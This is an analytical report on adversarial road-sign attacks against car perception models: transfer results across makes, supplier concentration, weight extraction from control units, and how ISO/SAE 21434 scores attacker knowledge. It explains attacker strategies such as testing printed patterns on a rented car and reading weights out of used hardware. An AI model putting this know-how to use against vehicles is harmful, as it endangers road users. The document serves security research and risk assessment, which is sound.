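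DiffSign may also exploit sign detectors' reliance on shape and color, which is probably common to any system that reads signs from a distance, whoever built it. When the team removed the lettering from its false stop signs, only 19 percent of people still recognized a stop sign, but a detector did 82 percent of the time. Removing the octagonal shape instead lowered the detector's rate to 62 percent, and removing the red color lowered it to 69 percent. The team says it does not yet understand why the attack transfers so well.

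This result conflicts with Jia and colleagues' finding that hiding attacks transferred better than appearing attacks between public detectors. They reasoned that erasing a sign's features is easier than imitating them. That may be true of single images, but in a car, memory can make appearing attacks transfer better.

The test on the two cars has gaps. The team reports a different sign for each car, the 5 km/h limit on one and the children warning on the other, so it can't separate the effect of the make from that of the sign. It also doesn't report showing the cars ordinary logos of similar shape and color, which would reveal how often they display a false sign without an attack. Some of the success may come from the pictures' resemblance to real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine sign.

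### A platform without results

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a three-page demonstration paper, presents a platform that links a driving simulator to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, and it can record a driver's brain activity and eye movements during a test. Its list of supported commercial vehicles includes the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, the Xiaomi SU7, the XPeng G6 and P7+, and Luxeed, a brand of Huawei and Chery.

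The paper reports no measurements for any of these cars, such as success rates or numbers of runs. It also doesn't say which attacks the researchers tried on which vehicle, or how the simulator connects to a closed production car. If the platform feeds images directly into the car's computer, its results would apply to an attacker with that access and not to someone who puts up a sign. For now, the list of makes shows which cars the platform supports but provides no evidence on how attacks carry over from one make to another.

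### Two ways to read the cross-make result

The rooftop test can be read as reassuring, because no published pattern makes every passing car miss a stop sign. Each of the two successful patterns worked on only one of the two cars that read stop signs, and no pattern affected how any car read a speed limit sign.

This reading holds for the attacks in the test, which date from 2018 to 2022. Wang and colleagues computed each pattern on a single surrogate. They did not test the cars with patterns computed on several dissimilar surrogates at once, although such patterns have transferred much better between public detectors. There may be a general hiding attack that no one has tested on a production car.

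Car 2, from one of the best-selling brands in the United States, missed a stop sign in six runs out of six with two patterns whose designers knew nothing about its model. An attacker interested in that car would not care about the average over the others. They could print the six stop sign patterns, rent the car for an afternoon and keep whichever worked. Without testing, an attacker who picked a pattern at random would have had a one in three chance of choosing one that worked.

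The evidence for the second reading is stronger, because one vulnerable car is enough to show that such an attack is possible. The 84 failed runs don't show that the other cars are safe, since they covered only a few patterns at walking pace in good light. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars, but the names remain secret, so owners of the five listed models can't tell whether theirs is car 2.

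Cars of both makes in the DiffSign test displayed signs that were not there. Two makes are a small sample, and the result is compatible with as few as 22 percent of makes being vulnerable, but so far no published test on several makes has found one that resists this false-sign attack.

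## How unknown the model in a car really is

An attacker who wants to mislead cars of ten makes may face fewer than ten unknown perception models. Carmakers often buy perception software from a supplier, so two competing makes may use the same product to detect signs. Two cars with the same name also sometimes run different perception models because they come from different years or countries.

### Who supplies whom

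Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells carmakers a chip with software that finds lanes, vehicles and signs in the camera image. According to Mobileye's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US financial regulator, it works with more than 50 carmakers, though eight carmakers accounted for 82 percent of revenue, and more than 230 million vehicles contain its chips. In the first nine months of 2026, its chip shipments rose 11 percent while world car production fell by about 1 percent, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026).

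Two Chinese companies, Momenta and Horizon Robotics, are also important suppliers. Momenta sells driving software. By mid-2026 it had 26 carmaker customers and had equipped more than a million cars, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Just Auto's *Momenta targets 752m Hong Kong listing* reports that Momenta's customers in February 2026 came from nine of the world's ten largest carmaker groups, and Gasgoo's *Momenta Launches Hong Kong IPO* names several more customers. Horizon Robotics sells chips and licenses algorithms, and says it reaches 27 carmakers with 42 brands.

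Nvidia and Qualcomm also supply chips, and Mobileye lists both as competitors. Toyota plans to use an Nvidia computer in its next generation of automated cars, according to *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (Sali, Meribout and colleagues, 2025). The table lists makes named in these sources.

| Source of the system | Makes |
|---|---|
| Mobileye | Zeekr, Polestar, Mahindra, Volkswagen (for driverless vehicles) |
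| Momenta | BMW (in China), Audi, Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz, Toyota, Honda, Ford, GM, BYD, SAIC |
| Horizon Robotics | Volkswagen (through a joint venture in China) |
| Nvidia | Toyota |
| The carmaker itself, at least in part | Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, GM, Volvo, NIO, XPeng, Li Auto |

Volkswagen appears in three rows, and Toyota, Mercedes-Benz and GM in two each, so an attacker who knows only that a car is a Toyota can't tell whose model it runs.

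The Chinese market for driver assistance is highly concentrated. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, Horizon Robotics supplied 47.7 percent of basic driver assistance systems in Chinese domestic brands. In navigation assistance, where the car follows a route while the driver supervises, three companies held 89 percent of the market. Horizon had 14.4 percent and an unnamed Chinese company 15.2 percent, which leaves about 59 percent for an unnamed US company. For the urban version of this function, Gasgoo reports that Huawei and Momenta together held 72.8 percent in April 2026. The shares in these rankings can't be added, because they cover different segments and probably different products. Horizon mainly supplies chips and Momenta software, so one car may count toward both.

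### Chips, software and weights

Two makes with a common supplier may share a chip, a program or the model's weights. An attacker faces the same target in both cars only if the weights are identical and the cars prepare the camera image in the same way.

A shared chip is the weakest evidence of a shared model, because a chip runs whatever software engineers load onto it. More than 95 percent of the chips that Horizon Robotics shipped in 2025 reached carmakers through partner companies, which may supply their own software. Horizon's algorithms can also run in products that don't carry its name. One of the world's largest car parts groups began licensing them in 2025, and licenses and services brought Horizon more revenue than its chips and systems did. An attacker who relies on the label on a car's chip could therefore wrongly conclude that two cars share a model, or that they don't.

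The link is closer at Mobileye, which designs its chips and software together. With its newer chips, carmakers can customize how the car drives but build on the same core perception software. Two makes might therefore share a detector but respond differently to a false speed limit, for example if one adjusts the cruise control and the other only displays a symbol. An attack would then fool the detector in both cars but do more harm in the one that adjusts its cruise control.

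Momenta adapts a common platform, which it calls Mainline, to different carmakers and car models. These cars clearly share software, but adapting it to other cameras or another country may involve retraining, which would change the weights. The suppliers describe their platforms in general terms, so it is unclear whether any two makes run identical weights. If the weights are related but not identical, an attack developed on one make still has to transfer to the other.

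### One badge, several models

The two 2016 Teslas that misread McAfee's taped sign had a Mobileye camera and chip. Tesla has since switched to its own computer, and a recent version is called HW4. McAfee's result for the 2016 cars is therefore about Mobileye's product rather than Tesla's.

The system can also change within one car model. Zeekr, a Chinese electric brand, introduced Mobileye's SuperVision system in 2021. According to Mobileye, Zeekr decided in 2024 to use an in-house system for at least a major part of 001 production. Someone standing by the road can't tell which system an approaching 001 has.

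Equipment levels add to the variation. Mobileye's basic system uses one forward camera, while SuperVision combines eleven cameras and two chips. If a carmaker offers a basic and an advanced system as options, an attacker who tested a sign on the basic one may face quite different software in the advanced one. Mobileye says about 1,400 vehicle models have used its products, a count that includes variants for different countries and years.

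Some regional differences result from law. Starting with model year 2027, a US rule will ban the sale of connected vehicles whose software for automated driving or external communication has a sufficient link to China or Russia. A carmaker that uses such Chinese software in China will need different software for its American cars. The rule may not cover ordinary driver assistance, because its provision on driving software refers to automated driving systems.

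Software updates can change the model in a car that someone already owns. Sali and colleagues write that Tesla changes its network with new updates. Momenta had an earlier model called R6 and planned to put its R7 model into production cars from the third quarter of 2026. Cars with different Momenta models are therefore likely to be on the road together for some time.

Carmakers change suppliers much more slowly. Mobileye says that carmakers generally keep complex technology until they redesign the car, and that fitting its products into a new customer's cars takes one to three years after the carmaker chooses them. An attacker who has identified a car's supplier can therefore rely on that knowledge for years.

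### Ten makes and three suppliers

A simple calculation shows how sharing models between makes affects the risk. Suppose an attacker prints one pattern that has a 20 percent chance of misleading the model in any given make. In the first case, ten makes run ten independent models. In the second, three suppliers serve five, three and two of the makes, and all makes with the same supplier run identical weights.

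Let *p* be the chance that the pattern misleads a supplier's model, and nⱼ the number of makes that supplier *j* serves. If *X* is the number of makes affected, then

E[X] = p Σⱼ nⱼ and Var(X) = p(1 − p) Σⱼ nⱼ².

The expected number depends only on the total, so it is 0.2 × 10 = 2 in both cases. The variance depends on the sum of the squares. For ten separate models, that sum is 10 × 1² = 10 and the variance is 1.6, while for three suppliers the sum is 5² + 3² + 2² = 38 and the variance is 6.08. Economists measure market concentration with the same sum of squares, calculated from market shares.

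Identical weights are an extreme assumption, so the table also includes an intermediate case. In this case, the pattern has a one-in-three chance of suiting a supplier's whole family of models. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of misleading each make in that family. Otherwise, it misleads none of them. Each make's overall chance of being misled is still 20 percent.

| Outcome | Ten independent models | Three suppliers, related models | Three suppliers, identical models |
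|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of makes affected | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No make affected | 10.7% | 33.2% | 51.2% |
| At least five affected | 3.3% | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| At least seven affected | 0.09% | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| All ten affected | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

With identical models, the attacker misleads none of the ten makes about half the time, compared with one time in nine with independent models. But the chance of misleading all ten rises from one in ten million to one in 125. The average is the same in both columns, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss a difference that is very large for someone worried about a pattern that works on most of the traffic at a junction.

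The expected number of affected makes stays the same only if the attacker chooses a pattern without testing it. An attacker could instead test patterns on one car, as its owner could, and use one that works. With independent models, the tested make is certain to be affected and the other nine each have a 20 percent chance, so the expected number is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. If the tested car's model comes from the supplier with five customers and all five run identical weights, the expected number is 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6. In the intermediate case it is 4.4. Concentration therefore gives a larger advantage to an attacker who can test patterns first than to one who can't.

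All three columns are based on the assumption that suppliers' models fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. Models from different companies may rely on the same features, such as the red octagon of a stop sign, and sensor attacks can affect several models at once. Any such dependence further raises the chance of a very large failure. The example also counts every make equally, though a make that sells ten times as many cars exposes far more people.

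Nobody outside the industry can yet say which column is closest to reality for sign recognition. Wang and colleagues withheld the identities of the four cars in the rooftop test, so readers can't check whether any of them shared a supplier.

### Open software, papers and patents

Some cars run a driving model that is public. Openpilot, the driver assistance software in the crash simulations described earlier, is open source, and anyone can download it along with its trained model. Chen and colleagues report that it supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users, who have driven more than 100 million miles with it. An attacker who knows which version a car runs is a white-box attacker, regardless of the car's make. The same weights may also steer cars of many makes, which is the extreme case in the ten-makes example.

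An attacker can learn little from openpilot about the systems that carmakers install, because it runs on a separate device that the owner adds. Openpilot is also rare, with roughly 23,000 Mobileye-equipped vehicles for each openpilot user, so an attacker who puts up a sign and waits may never encounter a car running it. An attack on openpilot makes more sense against a particular person known to use it.

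Companies that keep their models secret still publish much about them. Mobileye held 439 US patents and 98 European ones at the end of 2025, and a patent must describe its invention. The company's report to investors also lists the number of cameras in SuperVision, their directions and their fields of view. Neither the patents nor the report includes the model's weights, which the company can protect as trade secrets.

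Such details can still improve a surrogate. Sali and colleagues describe a Tesla patent that proposes finding the interesting regions of an image first and running the detector only on these, sometimes at higher resolution. An attacker who knew that a car did this could prepare images for the surrogate in the same way and avoid one common reason patterns fail to transfer. But a patent shows only that a company considered a design, not that any car uses it.

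Published information often omits the details an attacker would need. Sali and colleagues set out to compare academic detectors with those in commercial cars, but found that competition had kept companies from disclosing algorithms, firmware and sometimes even hardware. They write that Tesla "likely" uses YOLO, a family of public detectors, because YOLO is fast and accurate. An attacker who chose a surrogate on that basis would be guessing, as they are.

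A carmaker could also expose part of its model unintentionally by building on an open one. Wang and Liu made their trajectory predictor by adding a small set of trained weights to Llama 2 and leaving Meta's original weights unchanged. If a carmaker did the same, an attacker could download all of the model except the added weights. Their predictor is a research system, so it is not evidence that any production car works this way.

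Some threat models assume that the attacker can learn much more about the AI model. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can infer the likely architecture from a car's make and model and, in their gray-box case, can also use the make and model to obtain the weights. They did not try this on a production car. Make and model would often not be enough, since the attacker would also need to know the year, region, equipment level and installed software version.

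### Reading the model out of the hardware

Every car with a driving model contains a copy of it. A manufacturer can keep its training data on its own servers, but it has to give the weights to everyone who buys the car.

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe the attacker who benefits most from this, an analyst who buys a used control unit of the right type and studies it in a laboratory, with no deadline and no need for access to the victim's car. The approach works for anything that is the same in every unit, and a model's weights are normally the same in every car with that version. It does not work for a cryptographic key that differs from car to car. If several makes run identical weights, one used part could expose the model in all of them.

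Attacking some targets takes modest resources. In one published attack that Breier and Hou cite, researchers obtained the complete firmware of a production control unit in about three days. Basic equipment for some hardware attacks costs tens of dollars, and more advanced tools cost a few hundred. These prices exclude expertise, which can cost more. The first person to attack a type of component may need weeks or months to understand it, but someone repeating the attack needs only the published procedure and the same equipment.

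Researchers have also got into the computers that run driving models. Jing and colleagues, some of them from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, did this with a Tesla's lane detector. In December 2023, researchers from TU Berlin reported that they had gained full access to Tesla's Autopilot computer and could extract code and user data from it.

To get a working copy of the model, an attacker with access to a car's computer still has to find the weights, decrypt them if necessary, work out their format and reproduce the processing before and after the network. But the lane-marking attack on the Tesla did not need the weights, and a detector that the attacker can query without limit on a workbench can be nearly as useful as one whose weights the attacker knows.

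An attacker may also be able to learn about a model by measuring the chip that runs it. The chip's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions can depend on the numbers it processes, and Breier and Hou cite research in which such side channels exposed the parameters of machine learning models. The automotive attacks they review concern immobilizers, in-car communication, firmware and vehicle computers. These attacks are good evidence that outsiders can break into car hardware, but weaker evidence that someone could recover a large, current driving model from side channels at a reasonable cost.

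### Should security rest on a secret model?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain safe even if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A key is short, each user can have a different one, and its owner can replace it quickly after a leak. A cipher machine's design has none of these advantages, because many people share the same design and the army can't replace every machine overnight.

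By this standard, the weights of a driving model are a poor secret. Every car sold contains them, many cars share the same set, and replacing them takes a great deal of training and testing. Former employees, owners and people who buy used parts may all gain access. If an attack is prevented only because nobody has yet read out the weights, a single leak removes the protection from every car with that version. A manufacturer that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would test its cars against white-box attackers and treat secrecy as an additional protection.

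Kerckhoffs's principle fits cars less well than ciphers in one respect. Cryptographers can publish a good cipher and still rely on its key, but computer vision has no equally dependable way to protect a public model from adversarial examples. A carmaker that published its weights would remove a real obstacle to attackers and get no comparable protection in return. But a carmaker can follow the principle without publishing the weights, as long as the car would remain safe if they became public. Parts outside the model can help with this, such as an emergency brake with its own sensor.

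Defenders of secrecy can also argue that it makes attacks harder in practice. Most of the patterns in the rooftop test failed on cars whose models the researchers didn't know. Extracting a model requires a used part or a whole car, a laboratory and skills that few vandals have. Secrecy therefore excludes most of the people who might otherwise put a harmful sign beside a road, which gives some protection to a carmaker that can't fix a weakness at once.

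But the attacker has to do most of this work only once. After an expert has extracted a model and computed a pattern, anyone with the file can print it. When makes share a supplier, each target also takes less effort, since the same work may open up five makes instead of one. Secrecy also hinders the defense, because independent researchers can't examine the models and have to borrow cars and test them from the outside. With access to the model, an outside team might have been quicker to find a weakness like the one car 2 showed in the rooftop test.

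Secrecy keeps out casual attackers and delays others, but a manufacturer shouldn't count on it to stop a determined one. The length of the delay depends on the attacker's resources and on how often the model changes.

### What updates change

Frequent updates make a model's weights a little more like a cryptographic key, because the manufacturer can replace them. A used control unit may contain a model that most cars no longer run, and an adversarial pattern computed on that model may no longer work on updated cars. If an attacker needs three months to extract a model that changes every two months, the extracted copy will always be out of date.

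However, the new weights may resemble the old ones, in which case an old copy is still a good surrogate, as the transfer test by Sun and colleagues suggests. The attacker can also keep a car and receive each new model when legitimate users do, which would not be true of a new key.

Updates help more when the manufacturer uses them to repair a known weakness. A supplier that learns of a harmful pattern can retrain its model and offer the new version to all its customers, so carmakers that share a weakness through a common supplier can also get the fix from it. The carmakers still have to test the new version in each car model and deliver it. Some will do this faster than others, so even makes that began with identical weights will be exposed for different lengths of time. Cars that no longer receive updates will keep the weakness after the pattern and the explanation of why it works have become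 public.

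## How attacker knowledge enters automotive risk assessment

A carmaker that keeps its model secret has to judge how much that secrecy reduces the risk of an attack. One rating method in the industry's main cybersecurity standard adds difficulty points to an attack if the attacker needs confidential information, and enough points can lower the attack's feasibility rating from the highest level to the lowest.

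### What manufacturers have to do

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), legally binds manufacturers who seek approval for a vehicle type in a country that applies it. They need a certified system for managing cyber risk and an exhaustive risk assessment of the vehicle itself. The assessment must cover the threats listed in an annex, which range from attacks on the manufacturer's servers to interference with sensors. It must also cover "any other relevant risk", which is broad enough to include an altered road sign.

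The approval authority then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates sign attacks too low, the authority is less likely to test for them.

The regulation does not prescribe a way to calculate risk. It mentions the standard ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know. But the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and ISO/SAE (2021) describe the standard as a basis for the kind of management system the regulation requires.

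The standard's central procedure is the threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, set out its steps, which would look like this for a stop sign:

1. Identify what needs protection and what harm could follow. Here it is the correct reading of the sign, and the harm is a collision at a junction.
2. Describe the threat, which is that someone makes the car miss the sign.
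3. Rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
4. Work out the attack paths, meaning the ways in which someone could carry out the threat.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decide what to do about it.

In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 with high feasibility and 2 with very low feasibility. A moderate impact with high feasibility, a major impact with medium feasibility and a severe impact with low feasibility all give a risk of 3, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example is to use the highest feasibility among them.

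### Three example methods, none of them compulsory

Manufacturers must rate feasibility, but *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard prescribes no specific method. The standard's Annex G offers three example methods.

The simplest considers only how remote the attacker can be. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent position medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. Another example borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. It multiplies values for the attack vector *V*, the complexity *C*, the privileges *P* that the attacker needs and the user interaction *U*:

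E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U.

Breier and Hou calculate that *E* can't exceed 0.91 for any physical attack. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating, regardless of the car.

A printed sign fits both methods badly. An analyst who calls it a physical attack has to rate it very low. Another might rate it medium, arguing that nobody touches the car and comparing the sign with a Bluetooth attack from the roadside. Neither method has a separate factor for what the attacker knows, so a leak of the model's weights might not change the rating.

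The remaining example is the points method, which the standard calls the attack-potential approach. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a general standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou list the example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
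| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A low sum means an easy attack. Sums of 0 to 13 mean high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack. The window of opportunity describes how easily and for how long the attacker can get at the target. Abouelnaga and Jakobs illustrate the knowledge levels with examples from EVITA, an older European method with the same four levels. Restricted information circulates between organizations, such as a carmaker and its supplier. Information at the next level stays inside one organization, and only a few people have access to information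 at the highest level. EVITA gives 10 points for an elapsed time of up to six months, while the standard gives 17, so an analyst can't mix the two tables.

### Scoring a printed sign

Suppose a manufacturer wants to rate an attack that makes one of its cars miss a stop sign. The scores below rest on these assumptions:

- The pattern works on this car. None of the five factors measures how often an attack succeeds.
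- The attacker computes, prints and tries the pattern within a month (4 points).
- The attacker is an expert in machine learning (6 points).
- Placing the pattern takes a few unobserved minutes at the sign, which is an easy window (1 point).
- An ordinary computer and printer are enough (0 points).
- For a transfer attack, all the necessary knowledge is public (0 points), because anyone can download detectors and photographs of signs.
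- The white-box attacker needs the weights and the details of the image processing, which the company treats as confidential (7 points). In the table's third row the attacker already has them, as a former employee might.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
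| Transfer attack, five weeks | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| White-box, confidential data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| White-box, model from a used control unit | 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 30 | Very low |
| Someone who prints a finished file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |

The one-month transfer attack and the white-box attack with confidential data differ only in the knowledge they require. Confidential knowledge adds 7 points, which lowers the feasibility rating from high to medium and, if the impact is severe, the risk from 5 to 4. If the company classed the weights as strictly confidential, the sum would be 22 and the rating low.

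The effect of attacker knowledge on the rating depends on the other four factors. If they add up to 6 or less, an attack that needs confidential data still rates high. If they add up to 7 to 12, needing that data lowers the rating from high to medium, and at 13 it lowers the rating from high to low.

Time can matter more than knowledge. Going from four weeks to five adds 13 points, nearly twice as many as the confidential data adds. On this scale, a transfer attack that takes five weeks is less feasible than a white-box attack that takes four, although nobody can estimate the length of such a project to within a week.

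In the fourth row, the attacker reads the model out of a purchased control unit. This takes months, experts in both hardware and machine learning, and specialized equipment. Knowledge still gets 0 points because Breier and Hou count information as public if an attacker can recover it from a used part. Secrecy instead adds points for time and equipment. Once the attacker has shared the finished pattern, those points disappear and the last row applies.

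Some of the assumptions may be too cautious. The threat model in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* includes putting false signs on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, which may not break any traffic rules. An attacker who can carry the pattern around has an unlimited window of opportunity. The attack's success on two production cars also supports the rating of 0 points for knowledge.

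The assumption that the pattern works is harder to defend, since most patterns in the rooftop test failed. Breier and Hou give unreliable hardware attacks a higher score for elapsed time, because the attacker has to keep trying. But a sign stays in place, so each passing car is another attempt that takes no further effort from the attacker.

### The same effect without the design data

The points for confidential knowledge make sense only if the attacker needs that knowledge. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), from Ohio State University, tested this in a simulation of a lane-keeping function. The attack targets a vehicle's internal network rather than cameras or signs, and the attacker must already be able to read and change messages there, which a person with a printed pattern can't do.

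They compared an attacker who has the confidential design data with one who has none of it.

| | Without design data | With design data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest departure from the intended path | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Time outside the lane | 9.21 s | 9.20 s |
| Highest alarm rate of any monitor | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Points for time | 1 | 4 |
| Points for expertise | 3 | 6 |
| Points for knowledge | 0 | 7 |
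| Points for window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Points for equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and rating | 8, high | 21, low |

The car left its lane at 0.9 meters, and the monitors raise false alarms 1 percent of the time. The design data therefore gave the attacker almost no advantage, but treating the data as necessary for the attack added 13 points and lowered the risk value from 5 to 3.

Only 7 of the 13 points come from the knowledge factor. Adding those 7 to the first attacker's 8 would give 15, a medium rating. The rating falls to low because the researchers also assumed that an attack based on design data takes longer and requires more expertise. That assumption is debatable, since someone who already has the data might save time by using it.

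The simulated vehicle was small and moved at 20 km/h, so the distances are weak evidence about real cars, but the effect on the rating doesn't depend on them. If an attacker can do the same damage with public information as with design data, the easier path determines the feasibility rating. A manufacturer that considered only the attacker with design data would have rated the threat two levels too low.

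The method also ignores whether anyone would notice the attack. Four cruder attacks in the simulation got the same risk value of 5, even though at least one monitor flagged 66 to 100 percent of the false data in each. The standard has an example formula for risk, R = 1 + I·F, with numbers *I* for impact and *F* for feasibility, and ud din and Ahmed propose to extend it:

R = 1 + I · F · E,

where *E* is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack without design data stays at 4.91, while the crude attack that the monitors always detect drops to 1. An equivalent for road signs would have to estimate how soon a person notices the pattern and removes it.

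### How much the rating depends on the analyst

Analysts using the same table can still reach very different results. Breier and Hou give one hardware attack on a car's update check four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker. Feasibility is very low for the first person to attempt it. For someone repeating a published attack, it is high if they have their own control unit, medium if they have a workshop's access, and low if they have to get into a stranger's car.

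For *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, Jing (2025) interviewed 15 automotive security practitioners between November 2022 and March 2023. All 11 who worked on threat analysis complained about a lack of specific definitions and criteria. One said that a manufacturer and its supplier can analyze the same product and get very different results. Several said they used the analysis mainly in reaction to events, such as when developers want to remove a security function. The interviews covered car security in general, so they don't show how these practitioners would rate an attack on an AI model. They would probably disagree even more about that, because they have less experience with such attacks.

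It may also be a mistake to combine effort into one number. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tried to measure the effort of attacking a road sign classifier by corrupting its training data. The attack reduced accuracy from 94 to 6 percent. It took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the researchers found no common scale for adding these together. The attack corrupted half of the training images, but the measured time left out the hardest part for an outsider, which is getting access to a carmaker's data. The points method produces a single sum only because the standard's table sets how many weeks of work count as much as one confidential document.

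### Repeating a published sign attack

The 4 points for time and 6 for expertise in the sign example need supporting evidence. The best available evidence comes from *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, which Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented at the AI conference ECAI in 2023. They tried to reproduce the white-box version of GRAPHITE, a published method for computing patches that fool a sign classifier.

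Researchers who tried to reproduce a published patch attack found that the paper and its public code left out important settings. They had to repair faults in the code, and they wrote their own version. On digital images, its patches worked under 75.4 percent of the simulated viewing conditions, close to the published 77.5 percent. The rate fell to 55 percent when they computed patches with a different set of simulated conditions. In another test, they combined small errors in the patch's angle and color with blur, noise and changes in brightness, saturation and perspective, and only 7 to 18 percent of cases succeeded.

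They then printed patches on office paper and attached them to a real stop sign in a laboratory. The patches were fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked. They had expertise in both AI and security but limited time, and they did not find a reliable way to make working patches.

Full knowledge of the model thus did little to solve the physical problem. This supports rating the attacker as an expert, and it makes one month look optimistic. But the evidence comes from one attack by one small team, the physical test was exploratory, and two rebuilt patterns did work reliably in the rooftop test. Hamon and Junklewitz don't report how long their work took, so a manufacturer can't use it to assign the points for time.

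### Which attacker a test should assume

The rating depends heavily on the assumed attacker, and researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that anyone who tests a defense should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works. This assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, has a stronger case in cars because they stay in use for so long. Breier and Hou note that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attackers time to extract and share secrets. Outsiders without confidential information carried out all the hardware attacks on which Breier and Hou base their ratings. A "confidential" label may therefore hinder an attacker less than its 7 points suggest.

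White-box tests are also easy for a manufacturer to run, since it already has the weights, and omitting them can make a defense look stronger than it is. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a physical test in which models with a new defense read an altered speed limit sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 without it. The researchers used other models to compute the patches on the sign and left attacks with direct access to the defended network for future work, so the improvement may shrink against patches designed to defeat the defense itself.

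Other researchers object that the white-box attacker is too powerful to represent everyday risk. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the attackers in research papers with the answers of 271 industry practitioners. All the threat models applied to some systems in use, but the papers often assumed attackers had information that they would rarely have in practice. For a car, a black-box test on the finished vehicle also covers the memory, rules and emergency brake, which a test of the model alone leaves out. But as with the rooftop test, passing shows only that the car withstood the patterns that testers tried.

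*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) questions whether an attacker would compute a pattern when anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence from practice, including phishing pages that got past a detector with simple tricks. Hamon and Junklewitz use the same reasoning to argue for a lower threat rating, since changing a sign at random might have a similar effect to a computed pattern.

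Known attacks on cars mostly fit the view that attackers take the easier way in. The activists who stopped robotaxis used traffic cones, and car thieves have used inexpensive devices that inject messages into the car's internal network. Researchers often choose easier routes too. Of ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven used a debug, diagnostic, update or similar interface, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation.

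Under Breier and Hou's test, an easy attack makes a difficult one irrelevant if it causes at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. A bag over a stop sign scores 1 point, so it easily meets the condition about effort, but it is less clear that it causes as much damage. Human drivers can't see the sign either, and one of them will probably report it. A patch that leaves the sign readable to people could stay up for weeks and affect many more cars. The argument for simple attackers is therefore a good reason to require that a car cope with a missing sign, but it doesn't justify ignoring computed patterns.

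A manufacturer can test against all of these attackers, but it has to enter one feasibility rating for each threat. That rating should come from the easiest attack known to work on the car, even if that attack requires only a strip of black tape. Secrecy should lower the rating only if the manufacturer has evidence that attackers can't do the same damage without the secret information.
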